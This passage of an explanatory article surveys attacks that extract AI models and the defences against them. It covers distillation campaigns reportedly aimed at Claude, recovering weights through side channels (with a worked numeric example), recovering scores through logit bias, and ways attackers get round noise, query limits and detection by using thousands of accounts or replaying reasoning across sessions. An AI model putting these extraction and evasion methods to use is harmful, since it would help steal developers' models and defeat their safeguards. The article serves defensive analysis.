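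If the figures are roughly right, they also show that the number of queries wouldn't stop a determined attacker from measuring a Hessian. The Alibaba campaign peaked at almost 3 million exchanges a day. At that rate, a centred stencil for d = 4,096 would take 11 days, but such an attacker lacks access to an individual block.

### Parameters or behaviour

Researchers disagree about how much parameter extraction matters. Hasan and Vassilev consider extraction much more worrying if an interface reveals a model's internal structure as well as its behaviour. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, call extraction a systemic threat to online machine-learning services, with examples from finance and autonomous driving. But they define extraction as replicating what a model does, so their argument applies at least as much to copying a model's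 behaviour as to recovering its parameters.

Carlini and colleagues wanted to show that attacks on parameters can work against large deployed models. They don't expect anyone to steal an entire commercial language model bit for bit, and they leave open whether parameter attacks add to the threat from distillation. Klein stresses distillation because it can copy the results of reinforcement learning, the expensive training that refines a model's abilities. An analysis in Just Security cites a Brookings observation that distillation may partly explain how Chinese companies approach US performance with far less computing power.

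The threat depends on what the attacker wants. A competitor who wants a capable model has little use for the exact weights. Training on even a limited set of good answers, known as distillation, can improve the competitor's own model, whereas the weights of one block alone don't make a working language model. Exact weights are more useful to someone who wants to duplicate a small scoring model or calculate which inputs will fool it. For large language models behind a text interface, distillation is the easier attack today, since no one has demonstrated parameter extraction beyond the final layer.

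### Stolen files and side channels

An intruder who copies the weight file from a company's servers gets every parameter exactly, without querying the model. Restricting the model's outputs doesn't prevent this, so the company has to protect the file with access controls and other ordinary computer security.

Attackers can also use side channels, which are traces that a computation leaves outside its intended output, such as its running time, power consumption or pattern of memory access. Spielman and colleagues attacked a network inside an Intel SGX enclave, a protected area of memory that even the machine's administrator can't read. Their attacker controls the operating system and can see which memory pages the program uses after each instruction.

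Many activation functions call the exponential function, and common software calculates it by different routes for different arguments. In the code they examined, the route changes when the argument passes about 0.347 and again at about 88.723. Suppose a neuron passes 2x − 1 to this function. By varying x, the attacker finds that the route changes at x = 0.673 and x = 44.861. The weight is then

(88.723 − 0.347)/(44.861 − 0.673) = 2,

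and the bias is 0.347 − 2(0.673) = −1. A change of route therefore reveals the weights much as a kink does in a ReLU network, but the attacker doesn't need the network's output at all.

Spielman and colleagues recovered the first layer of a network with 11 inputs to an average error below 1 percent using about 20 runs per weight, and to more than five correct decimals using 55. They recovered deeper layers only in part. A developer can prevent this leak by using code that follows the same execution path for every input, and they call for the kind of checks that cryptographic software already receives.

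### Coarser, noisier or altered outputs

A model's owner can try to defend against finite differences by rounding the outputs or adding noise to them. On vision transformers, these defences stopped the attack only until Hasan and Vassilev lengthened the step. They don't claim that such defences can never work, but they recommend that tests let the attacker choose the step and measure how much the defence harms ordinary use. Stronger rounding would mainly affect customers who compare small differences in price or risk, while those who only read the most likely label would rarely notice.

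Noise could also mislead attackers about a language model's final layer. Carlini and colleagues suggest widening this layer with extra weights and feeding them random numbers. They made GPT-2 Small's hidden vector appear to have 1,024 entries instead of 768. The extra weights can be small enough to have little effect on predictions. But if the service draws new random numbers for every query, an attacker could repeat a query and average the answers to reduce the noise.

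To counter distillation, the three US agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected attackers, so that the answers are less useful for training. If the suspicion is wrong, a paying customer gets worse answers without knowing it. The agencies also report that the attacking companies already check the quality of answers to detect such countermeasures.

### Withholding numbers and reasoning

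A service can also return only text. This removes the raw outputs that finite differences need, but legitimate users lose a measure of the model's confidence. Carlini and colleagues tested a partial version of this defence, in which the attacker can't see log-probabilities but can still set biases. They raised and lowered the biases until the most likely token changed, which recovered each score to 18 bits of precision with 3.7 queries. With log-probabilities visible, they recovered each score to 23 bits with a quarter of a query. Hiding the log-probabilities therefore multiplied the number of queries by about 15 but didn't stop the attack.

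Removing the bias setting as well blocks these versions of the attack, but developers use that setting to control what a model writes, for example to keep it to a fixed format. Carlini and colleagues propose replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, which would preserve some of these uses. A service could also allow biases and log-probabilities only in separate queries, which would make the attack about ten times more expensive.

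None of this prevents distillation, which works with text alone. The closest equivalent defense is to hide the model's reasoning and show only its answers, which makes those answers harder for users to check. The reported campaigns suggest that attackers can get around this too. Besides Alibaba's fixed instruction, Anthropic describes how Moonshot extracted reasoning by replaying material across sessions, despite protections against that.

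### Query limits

Query limits work well against a single account. At 10,000 queries a day, one account would need about nine years to measure a centred Hessian for d = 4,096. But if the work were spread across 20,000 accounts, the same measurement would take only 1,678 queries from each. According to The Hacker News, Anthropic found a proxy network (a service that resells access to Claude) that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned. Low limits would also burden legitimate customers who process large amounts of data.

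Carlini and colleagues consider a narrower limit, a cap on the number of queries with a bias that a customer can make for each prompt. It is meant for their attack, which needs at least as many scores per prompt as the hidden vector has entries. To stop someone with many accounts, the service would have to keep a shared record of all customers' queries, which creates a privacy risk. The cap also has to be the same for models of every width, or it would reveal the width.

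### Detecting suspicious queries

Anthropic looks for signs of distillation in its traffic, such as coordinated accounts and requests meant to draw out Claude's reasoning. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns* reports that the company has also introduced stricter checks for educational, research and start-up accounts. These checks slow access for genuine users. Anthropic reported far more exchanges in September than in February. Better detection may account for part of the increase, but the campaigns evidently continued. Stronger protection on one model may also just move an attack elsewhere. Infobae reports that Zhipu gave up on Anthropic's most advanced model, Fable, because its defences were harder to break, and turned to the older Opus 4.6.

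A finite-difference attack should be easier to detect than distillation, because a stencil consists of thousands or millions of inputs close to one point. A service could store recent inputs and flag accounts that send too many near-duplicates. Storing the inputs takes space and puts customers' privacy at risk. The service could also flag legitimate users, such as an analyst who changes one input at a time to see how it affects a risk score.

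An attacker could respond by spreading the stencil across accounts, mixing it with ordinary queries or using longer steps. Hasan and Vassilev tested only rounding and noise, so how well detection would work against their attack is unknown. Carlini and colleagues warn that detectors proposed for other attacks on machine learning have often failed once attackers adapted.

The attacker could also avoid clusters by drawing inputs at random and averaging the outputs, as NN-LIFT does. That takes far more queries than a stencil, so a detector that forced attackers to switch methods could make extraction much harder, even if it never identified them.
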